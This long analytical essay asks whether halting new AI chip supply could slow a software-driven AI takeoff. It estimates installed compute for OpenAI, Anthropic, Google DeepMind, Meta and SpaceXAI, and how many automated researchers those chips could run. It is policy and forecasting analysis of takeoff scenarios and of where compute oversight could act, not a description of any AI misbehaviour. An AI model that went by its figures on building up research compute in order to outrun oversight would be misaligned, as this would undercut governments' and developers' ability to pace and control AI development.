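# Chips already installed or new chip supply: which one matters in a fast AI takeoff

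## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips in large data centres. Governments that want influence over AI have often targeted these chips because they are expensive and very few factories make them. The United States has export controls, rules that forbid or require a licence for the sale of AI chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to certain countries. A government could go further and limit chip production. These measures mostly affect chips not yet in use. If AI progress sped up sharply over a few months, would stopping the supply of new chips slow it?

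Halting deliveries of new chips might not slow a fast AI takeoff. AI improves partly through more computing power and partly through better software, meaning the algorithms, training methods and data that get more out of the same chips. A software-driven takeoff is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability caused by better software while the number of chips stays roughly fixed. It would run on chips that companies already had, so a halt in deliveries might start to slow it only after most of the change had happened. But companies have been adding chips so quickly that most of their computing power at any moment comes from recently added chips. A halt that came early enough would leave them with much less computing power for a takeoff.

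The question has become less hypothetical during 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, as are OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. A doubling of pace is still far short of a takeoff. Outsiders can also do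 little to check these claims, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Stock and flow

The installed base is the total stock of AI chips operating in data centres at a given date. New chip supply is the flow of chips that companies make and sell after that date.

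Suppose a world starts the year with 12 million identical chips installed, 6 million of which arrived during the previous year, and another 1 million are due each month. If deliveries stop on 1 January, the world has 12 million chips at the end of March instead of 15 million, a fifth fewer. At the end of December it has 12 million instead of 24 million, or half. The halt would have little effect on a takeoff that lasts three months, but would leave one that lasts a year far short of chips by the end.

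If the halt came a year earlier, the world would enter January with 6 million chips and still have 6 million at the end of March, instead of 15 million. The takeoff would be just as short, but it would have 60% fewer chips. Real growth has been fast enough for this to matter. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, chips shipped in the past two years would account for most of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out.

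Deployment lag is the time between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. If the lag in the invented world is three months, a ban on sales that begins on 1 January does not affect the data centres until April, because companies are still installing chips they bought in the autumn.

### What the chips do, and how to count them

Developers use computing power, or compute, in three ways. A final training run produces the model that the developer releases. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, many of which fail. Inference compute runs models after training, whether they are answering customers or doing research.

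*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, over slightly later periods, the estimates are 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research work. These are shares of spending, and the shares of actual computation could be different because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Serving customers takes additional compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

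An automated researcher is a running copy of an AI model that does research a human would otherwise do. It needs inference compute to run and experiment compute to test its ideas. A developer could run more automated researchers without buying chips by moving over some of the chips that serve its customers. It would lose revenue, and the new researchers would compete with each other for experiment compute.

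Chips also differ in computing power, so they are usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format now common in both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The world had about 20 million H100e by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

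The unit is based on specifications and can overstate a chip's performance in practice. Nvidia's H800 counts the same as the H100 because it matches it in peak operations, but it moves data more slowly to and from memory and between chips. Denain and Wu therefore assumed that developers get a smaller share of peak performance from the H800 than from the H100.

### Three feedback loops

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops that might cause this in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

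In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and the techniques used after a model's main training. The resulting better models then do the next round of research. The main delay is training, which takes about three months for a new leading model. Improvements made after the main training take much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Existing factories then produce better chips. They can start making a new design within weeks, but a few new chips add little to the millions already in use. Davidson and colleagues use the growth of Nvidia's AI revenue, which had doubled about every 12 months, as a rough guide to growth in the number of chips. At that rate, factories would need about a year to make as many chips as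 already exist. The wait could be shorter if frontier training runs used a larger share of the new chips.

The chip production loop has AI and robots building more factories, along with the mines and machines that supply them. New factories take years.

Only the software loop can run without new hardware. A better training method is a change to code, and a developer can try it the same day on the chips it already has. The other two loops improve AI through different or additional hardware, which someone has to make and install in data centres. Davidson and colleagues also expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it. They add that all these lags could shorten as AI improves.

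New chips could still matter a great deal after a software-driven takeoff begins. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a rapid burst of software progress fades after gains equivalent to roughly a thousandfold increase in compute. Better and more numerous chips then drive a slower second phase. A halt in chip supply would have little effect on the initial burst but could slow the second phase considerably.

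### The argument in five steps

The case that supply measures come too late has five steps.

1. AI systems can do most of the work of AI research.
2. The chips already installed can run enough automated researchers to speed that research up greatly.
3. Progress can then accelerate without more chips.
4. The takeoff is shorter than the delay before supply measures bite.
5. So only measures that reach installed chips act in time.

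Eth and Davidson (2025) set out steps 1 to 3, with varying confidence, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They say many researchers expect full automation of AI research in the coming years or decades, and ask what would follow. Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have already begun to take over more of the work of building their successors, and it proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs.

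Eth and Davidson are firm on step 2. They argue that soon after full automation, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

They are more cautious about step 3, calling acceleration on fixed hardware "plausible". They name two obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new model takes months to train. They hope both can be overcome because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

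Others think research depends much more on growing compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, and which rules out a takeoff through software alone. This is an assumption of the model, so it clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, counts the research compute that Anthropic would have had reason to add as AI made its researchers more productive. By this accounting, AI explains less than half of the speed-up METR measured.

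The argument can hold even if step 3 partly fails. When AI first replaces human researchers, progress could jump to a much faster pace and then stay at that pace or slow down. That would not be a takeoff as defined above, but if the jump were large, a great deal could still happen before any supply measure had an effect.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states step 4 most plainly. It argues that if takeoff is fast, the location of the chips is already determined, because policies on factories and energy matter over the next decade and not before 2028. The post deals with where factories go and with competition between the West and China. After other forum users objected, its author added a note accepting that export controls on chips probably would matter, but still doubting that production policy would. Step 4 is therefore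 better supported for factories than for finished chips, because a ban on finished chips can cut new installations after about one deployment lag.

Step 4 also doesn't specify when a government adopts the measure. A measure that takes two years to work is useless if a government adopts it in the first week of a three-month takeoff, but if the government adopts it three years earlier, it has a year to shrink the installed base before the takeoff begins.

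Step 5 is an inference from the other four, and Eth and Davidson draw it only in part. They call rules that track chips or set thresholds on training compute a valuable start, but say that a software-driven takeoff may also require monitoring companies' research progress and the most powerful models they use internally. One measure that affects the use of installed chips already exists on a small scale. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Such a wait slows the research a company runs on the chips it already has, however many more it buys.

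### Slowing the leader and holding back a rival

Some people who argue about chip policy want to slow the leading developer, wherever it is, so that safety work can keep up. Others want to hold back a rival country, which in the American debate means China.

US export controls serve only the second aim. They do not limit the chips that American developers use at home, and most frontier developers are American. During a takeoff, OpenAI or Anthropic could keep adding chips to its US data centres even under the strictest possible ban on sales to China. It might even find chips slightly easier to get, since chips barred from China would probably go to other buyers if factories were selling all they could make. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as half of a strategy in which they restrict China's supply of compute while domestic policy and international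 partnerships expand America's. Slowing an American leader by restricting chip supply would require a limit on production or on domestic sales.

One can hold both aims at once. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of their own AI development. It also asks the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

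The case for using controls to hold back China has usually depended on how close very powerful AI is. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right ...* (2026) accepts that strict controls might make sense if vastly superhuman AI were near, but recommends looser ones on the grounds that progress had levelled off. METR measured a speed-up later that year, which undercuts that premise.

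Davidson and colleagues point out that in a takeoff that runs on installed chips, whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can go faster and further. The five-step argument implies that a ban on chip sales to China would come too late to change much if it began during the takeoff. If the ban had begun years earlier, China would enter the takeoff with fewer installed chips and have no time to make up the difference. According to one reply to the forum post, if the United States had ten times China's compute, it could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good.

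*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that new supply matters because companies must keep buying each new generation of chips to compete at the frontier. This is true for a company whose competitors are still buying. If a production limit stopped deliveries to everyone, no company would fall behind for lack of new chips, and whether the leader slowed down would depend on how much research it could do with the chips it already had.

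## Counting installed chips and what each frontier developer can use

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so researchers have to estimate how many exist from company accounts. Epoch AI starts with chipmakers' revenue. In a hypothetical case, a company that took in $30 billion from a chip that sells for $30,000 must have sold about a million of them. Real chipmakers sell several kinds of chip at prices they don't publish, so Epoch estimates the prices from press reports and analysts' figures.

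How well this works depends on the chipmaker. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter and has disclosed how many chips it has shipped from its two recent generations, Hopper and Blackwell, so Epoch can check one against the other. For the TPU, the chip Google designs for its own data centres, Epoch uses the revenue of Google's supplier Broadcom. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the weakest, because they rely on indirect evidence and a few analysts. The top of a typical 90% range is about twice the bottom.

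The count covers the five largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It omits smaller designers and unsold chips. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, but Epoch expects this to make little difference while the total grows so quickly.

### Chips sold and chips operating

The world total of about 20 million H100e counts chips that companies had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips accounted for more than 13 million H100e. Many of the chips in the total weren't running yet. A chipmaker records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. Someone then has to finish the servers, ship them and install them in a data centre that has enough power.

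There is little evidence on how long chips take to start operating after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut the time to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore makes estimates with two deployment lags. If chips take one quarter to start operating, those in operation at the end of 2025 were the ones sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

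Assuming the same lag for every chip is a simplification, because some chips start work almost at once while others sit in storage. When sales are growing fast, the chips that start work soonest make up a large share of those running. Problems can also delay a whole generation of chips, as when overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025. Based on CoreWeave's experience, 16 million is the better of the two guesses, though a single company is weak evidence for a world total.

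At the end of 2025, chipmakers had shipped between 4 and 8 million H100e that were not yet in use. If a ban had stopped sales that day, the installed base would still have grown by between 25% and 67% over the following months as companies installed the chips they had already bought.

Figures for 2026 are less complete. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone came to about 2 million H100e in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a tenth of what the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch also found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Extrapolating that rate through 2026 gives about 52 million H100e sold by the end of December. About 41 million of those would be operating by then if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and about 32 million if they take two quarters.

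Counting chips in H100e, which is based on peak specifications, can also understate how much more AI research a newer set of chips can support. Epoch found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year in which capacity measured in H100e grew 2.6-fold.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

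Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among buyers by starting from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each buyer's capital spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%.

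Chip ownership is a poor guide to which developer could run a takeoff. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but much of its fleet serves outside customers or products such as search. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip under the company that owns it, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts it under the developer that uses it, so adding the two lists would count many chips twice.

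The table gives Epoch's estimates of use, in millions of H100e. They include research, training and the chips that serve customers.

| Developer | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | 90% range, Dec 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, multiplied by a guessed share |
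| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, multiplied by a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements and satellite images |

The five medians for December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the 16 million in operation, assuming a one-quarter lag. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems, image generators, scientific software and much else.

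At the end of 2025, all five developers got at least two-thirds of their compute from chips added that year. For Anthropic, the share was over 80%.

"Use" here means that a developer has the chips available. Epoch doesn't estimate how much of the time they sit idle.

### From gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five frontier developers to have published figures for its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

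The 1.9 gigawatts, or 1,900 megawatts, could be the power that the computing equipment draws or the power of the whole site, including cooling. Epoch gives the first reading a 90% probability. After small allowances for rounding and reporting errors, its median estimate for the computing equipment is 1,950 megawatts.

An H100 uses about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power. Networking and other equipment add roughly 14%, bringing the total to 1,453 watts. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, uses about 2,090 watts on the same basis but does the work of 2.53 H100s.

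Finally, Epoch estimates the mix of chips. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled what Nvidia was selling shortly before. That gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell by the end of 2025. Together, 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell provide 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e and draw about 4,240 watts, so each megawatt supports about 945 H100e.

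Multiplying 1,900 megawatts by 945 H100e per megawatt gives 1.8 million H100e. Epoch's full simulation gives slightly less, 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older A100 chips that do less work per watt.

The mix of chips affects the estimate much more than the rounding does. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have run 1.3 million H100e if it had used only H100s, and 2.3 million if it had used only GB200s. The mix depends on the deployment lag, since a longer lag means that fewer of the chips running at the end of 2025 were Blackwells.

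Epoch's second method uses spending instead of power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The close match for 2025 makes that estimate fairly solid, but the gap for 2024 means OpenAI's computing capacity could have grown anywhere from about threefold to 4.5-fold during 2025.

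Both methods leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could increase OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Leaving them out makes sense here because OpenAI probably can't reassign them to research. Epoch includes the equivalent chips at Anthropic's cloud partners because Anthropic pays for them, so the two companies' totals are not fully comparable. Those chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

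### The weaker estimates

Anthropic hasn't published its capacity, so Epoch relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That figure may be biased, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was writing to investors. About half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Blackwells, so Epoch uses 865 H100e per megawatt and estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e.

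Some independent evidence supports a figure of about that size. An Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses had around 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 fits less well. It was only 42% of OpenAI's, although according to the memo Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and a rush of new capacity late in the year could each explain some of the difference.

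The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are uncertain for a different reason. Outsiders know fairly well what the parent companies have bought, but not how they divide their chips internally. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch thinks about 3.42 million were operating. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes outside customers such as Anthropic, but also businesses that pay to use DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch guesses that DeepMind gets 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which is 46% of the operating chips, or 1.58 million H100e. Any share between about a third and two-thirds is plausible.

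Other evidence does little to narrow this down. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training work alone took about 40% of Google's compute. Adding the chips that serve Gemini to the public could push DeepMind's share above half, which is hard to reconcile with what Google has said about its cloud business. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it is equally possible that it had much less.

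Epoch assumes that about half of Meta's operating chips went to its AI lab and half to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. This assumption rests partly on offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast, and Epoch calls the range "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI is the easiest to count because most of its chips are in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which its parent company has described to investors. Epoch's pages give slightly different totals (615,000 and 635,000 H100e), and the main uncertainty is whether a second batch of chips at Colossus 2 was running by New Year.

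### Holdings in late 2026

No one has published a comparable table for the end of 2026. The figures below are extrapolations from spending, power forecasts and leases.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. If each dollar bought as much as it did in 2025, OpenAI would have about 5.3 million H100e by the end of 2026. Estimates based on power are similar. In the spring, some outside analysts forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If all the chips OpenAI added were as efficient as a GB200, it would then have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Epoch AI suggested about fourfold growth, which would mean 7 million. A range of 5 to 7 million seems reasonable.

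Anthropic filed to go public in October, so its spending is better documented. Its compute and infrastructure bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. Converting this spending into a number of chips is harder than it was for OpenAI, because Anthropic has been paying two very different prices for compute. About half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, went on short-term compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic said in its filing that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts.

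A recent deal gives some idea of how much more short-term rentals cost. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Blackwells, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 an hour per H100e. Epoch estimated that Meta paid $1.34 for its long-term rentals in 2025. If the short-term half of Anthropic's spending went to chips at the higher price and the rest to chips at the lower price, Anthropic had about 2.2 million H100e in the third quarter. If it paid the lower price for everything, it had about 3.4 million.

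The power forecast for Anthropic gives a higher figure: 5 to 6 gigawatts, at 865 H100e per megawatt, would be 4.3 to 5.2 million H100e. Anthropic would have needed to add a lot of capacity in the last months of the year to reach that. The estimate from spending deserves more weight because it is based on money the company has paid.

SpaceXAI, by contrast, has given up some of its chips. SpaceX's two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but a lease to Anthropic left about 1.1 million for its own AI work. The deal with Google would cut that to about 0.8 million, not counting any chips SpaceX has installed since.

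There is little evidence about DeepMind's and Meta's compute. If it grew in line with the world total, DeepMind would have about 4.1 million H100e at the end of 2026 and Meta about 2.6 million. DeepMind could easily have less, because Google expected slightly more than half of its compute to go to its cloud business in 2026.

Contracts reported in the news involve much larger numbers. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI signed the lease in August. The campus's capacity is more than five times all the power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so building and filling the campus would cost roughly $380 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI contracted in November for 457 megawatts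 of AMD chips over six years. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, of which Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion as conditional or open to cancellation.

Contracts like these mostly cover new chip supply, and a production limit could stop many of the chips from ever arriving. The contracts are also easy to count twice. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes debt that pays for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic, and separate debt for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. Those data centres are meant to house the same TPUs, so adding the two figures to get 2.4 gigawatts would be a mistake. Only part of this capacity was operating in 2026, because the TPUs arrive in about 16 batches over a little more than a year.

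### More compute without a new chip

If a takeoff began and deliveries stopped, a developer would still have three ways to get more compute for research.

A developer could move chips from serving customers to research. If research already uses a share *s* of its compute and the developer moves a fraction *f* of the rest, its research compute grows by a factor of 1 + *f*(1 − *s*)/*s*. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two, with some 900,000 H100e on research. Moving half of the other chips would have given its researchers 1.5 times as much compute, and moving all of them would have doubled it. OpenAI's total compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a doubling equals about six months of normal growth.

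A developer that moves its chips from serving customers to research gives up revenue. OpenAI was earning over $25 billion a year by February 2026, so cutting off every customer for three months would have cost it more than $6 billion. Anthropic would lose much more, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. It might also gain less. Most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, and if that was still true in 2026, moving every remaining chip would less than double its research compute. But rapid sales growth since then may have shifted the balance towards customers, which would give Anthropic more chips to move.

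These sums leave out longer-term damage. Customers who lose access may not come back, and lenders have financed Anthropic's data centres on the expectation that it will have money to pay its leases. On the other hand, a developer could start with its free users, who bring in little revenue. Demand for AI already exceeded the industry's supply in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so few idle chips were available to move first, and a developer could hardly do any of this unnoticed.

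DeepMind and Meta's lab can also ask their parent companies for more chips. If Google had given DeepMind all its operating chips at the end of 2025, DeepMind's compute would have grown from 1.58 to 3.42 million H100e, a factor of 2.2. The factor would have reached 3.1 once Google installed the chips it had already bought. The gain for research alone could be larger. Google's research spending is weak evidence that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for research, so devoting all the operating chips to research would have more than tripled that amount.

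This would be very expensive for Google, which would have to break contracts with cloud customers and take chips away from search and advertising. If Google left its cloud business alone and gave DeepMind only the internal chips DeepMind doesn't already use, about 0.74 million H100e, DeepMind's compute would increase by a factor of about 1.5. Meta's lab could increase its compute by a factor of at most about 1.8, using chips taken from recommendation systems that support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year.

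Google could also hurt a competitor in the process, because Anthropic rents some of those chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". In a race between developers, owning the chips gives an advantage that a table of who uses them doesn't show.

The third way is to rent from someone else, and Anthropic has shown how quickly this can happen. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with 280,000 to 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to the total Anthropic had been using five months earlier. SpaceX had already bought, installed and used the chips, so no new ones had to be made.

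Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, or $15 billion a year, more than twice its entire cloud bill for 2025. Under this and the other agreements the two companies had signed by October, Anthropic can buy up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Costly short-term compute of this kind was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

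Renting could in principle add far more than a quarter. With a one-quarter lag, companies other than the five developers had about 10 million operating H100e at the end of 2025, more than five times what OpenAI had. Long-term contracts cover much of that, so a developer would have to buy out the existing users. The hourly price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% by May 2026, probably in large part because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. A developer that tried to rent several million H100e at once would push the price up much further.

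A developer can also lose rented chips more easily than chips it owns. Either side can end Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first and March 2027 for the second. SpaceX also runs a frontier developer, so if a takeoff lasted longer than three months, SpaceX could take the chips back and use them itself.

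## How many automated researchers the installed chips could run

AI models read and write text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word each. Dividing the tokens a developer's chips can produce in a day by the tokens needed to do a day of human work gives the number of automated researchers the developer could run.

In October 2025 Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI and called the result "digital workers". The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it measures how many workers the chips can support, not how much of a researcher's job the models can handle.

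### From chips to digital workers

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e at the time and used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. At their peak, those chips could perform roughly 8 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations a day. Chips running language models fall far short of their peak, largely because they wait for data from memory, so Epoch assumed they achieve 5% to 30% of peak. That leaves about 10²⁵ operations a day.

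A model performs about two operations per token for each of its active parameters, the stored numbers it uses to produce that token. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, its leading model in October 2025. Epoch guessed that it had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations. At that rate the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

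Epoch also estimated tokens from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Companies that build on OpenAI's models would add about a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported 980 trillion a month across its models, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so Epoch's figure is at least plausible.

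One way to estimate how many tokens a day of human work takes is to use the speed of thought. If people think at about 380 words a minute, they get through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and OpenAI's chips could do the work of 80 million people. This estimate assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth the same as a token of human thought.

The other answer comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 2.4 million to 24 million people.

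Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. The median lies near the middle of the METR-based range, which seems sensible because the METR figures come from work that GPT-5 actually did. Epoch put the total staff of the frontier developers at about 10,000, not all of whom do research. The median is 700 times that number, and the bottom of the range is 40 times it.

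### The same calculation for late 2026

OpenAI probably had 5 to 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. If it used half of them for inference, as it did in 2025, it had about 3 million for inference, just over six times Epoch's figure. With everything else unchanged, the count rises from 7 million digital workers to about 44 million. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic could have run 16 to 25 million digital workers on the chips it had in the third quarter.

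Models now spend much of their time working as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as code editors, which puts a different kind of load on chips. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, recorded and replayed coding sessions to see how well different chips handled them. The median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. The chips can reuse most of their earlier computation on the input but have to keep the results in memory, so memory often limits how many agents a chip can serve.

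The most important assumption is the number of tokens per task. METR's tasks have clear goals and quick ways to check an answer. An automated researcher that can choose a promising direction, run a study for weeks and notice when a result is wrong might have to reason for much longer, try many approaches and repeat failed work. Nobody knows how many more tokens that would take. The table shows how many digital workers OpenAI's inference chips could support if each task took 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many tokens as Epoch's median estimate.

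| Tokens per task | October 2025 (0.48 million H100e) | End of 2025 (0.87 million) | Late 2026 (3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's median | 7 million | 13 million | 44 million |
| 10 times more | 700,000 | 1.3 million | 4.4 million |
| 100 times more | 70,000 | 130,000 | 440,000 |
| 1,000 times more | 7,000 | 13,000 | 44,000 |

If a capable researcher needs 1,000 times more tokens, the chips OpenAI had in October 2025 would have supported fewer workers than the frontier developers already employed. The late-2026 chips would support about four times as many.

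### Agents per megawatt

Benchmarks now measure how many agents a chip can run, which avoids guessing at operations per token. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes one that replays recorded sessions of coding agents fixing problems in public software, and adds agents until the system responds too slowly.

The main test model is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 49 billion active parameters. Nvidia reports that its GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, ran 57.5 agents per chip, or 61,400 per megawatt. The older H200, from the Hopper generation, ran 1.4 agents per chip, or 2,600 per megawatt. Both results are for the slowest speed Nvidia lists, about 30 tokens a second for each agent.

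The megawatts here cover only the processors and their memory. If a GB300 needs as much power as a GB200 once servers and networking are included, a megawatt runs about 27,500 agents. Suppose OpenAI had 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, the low end of the forecasts, and used half for inference, including about 2 gigawatts for Blackwell chips. Those chips could run about 55 million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro at once.

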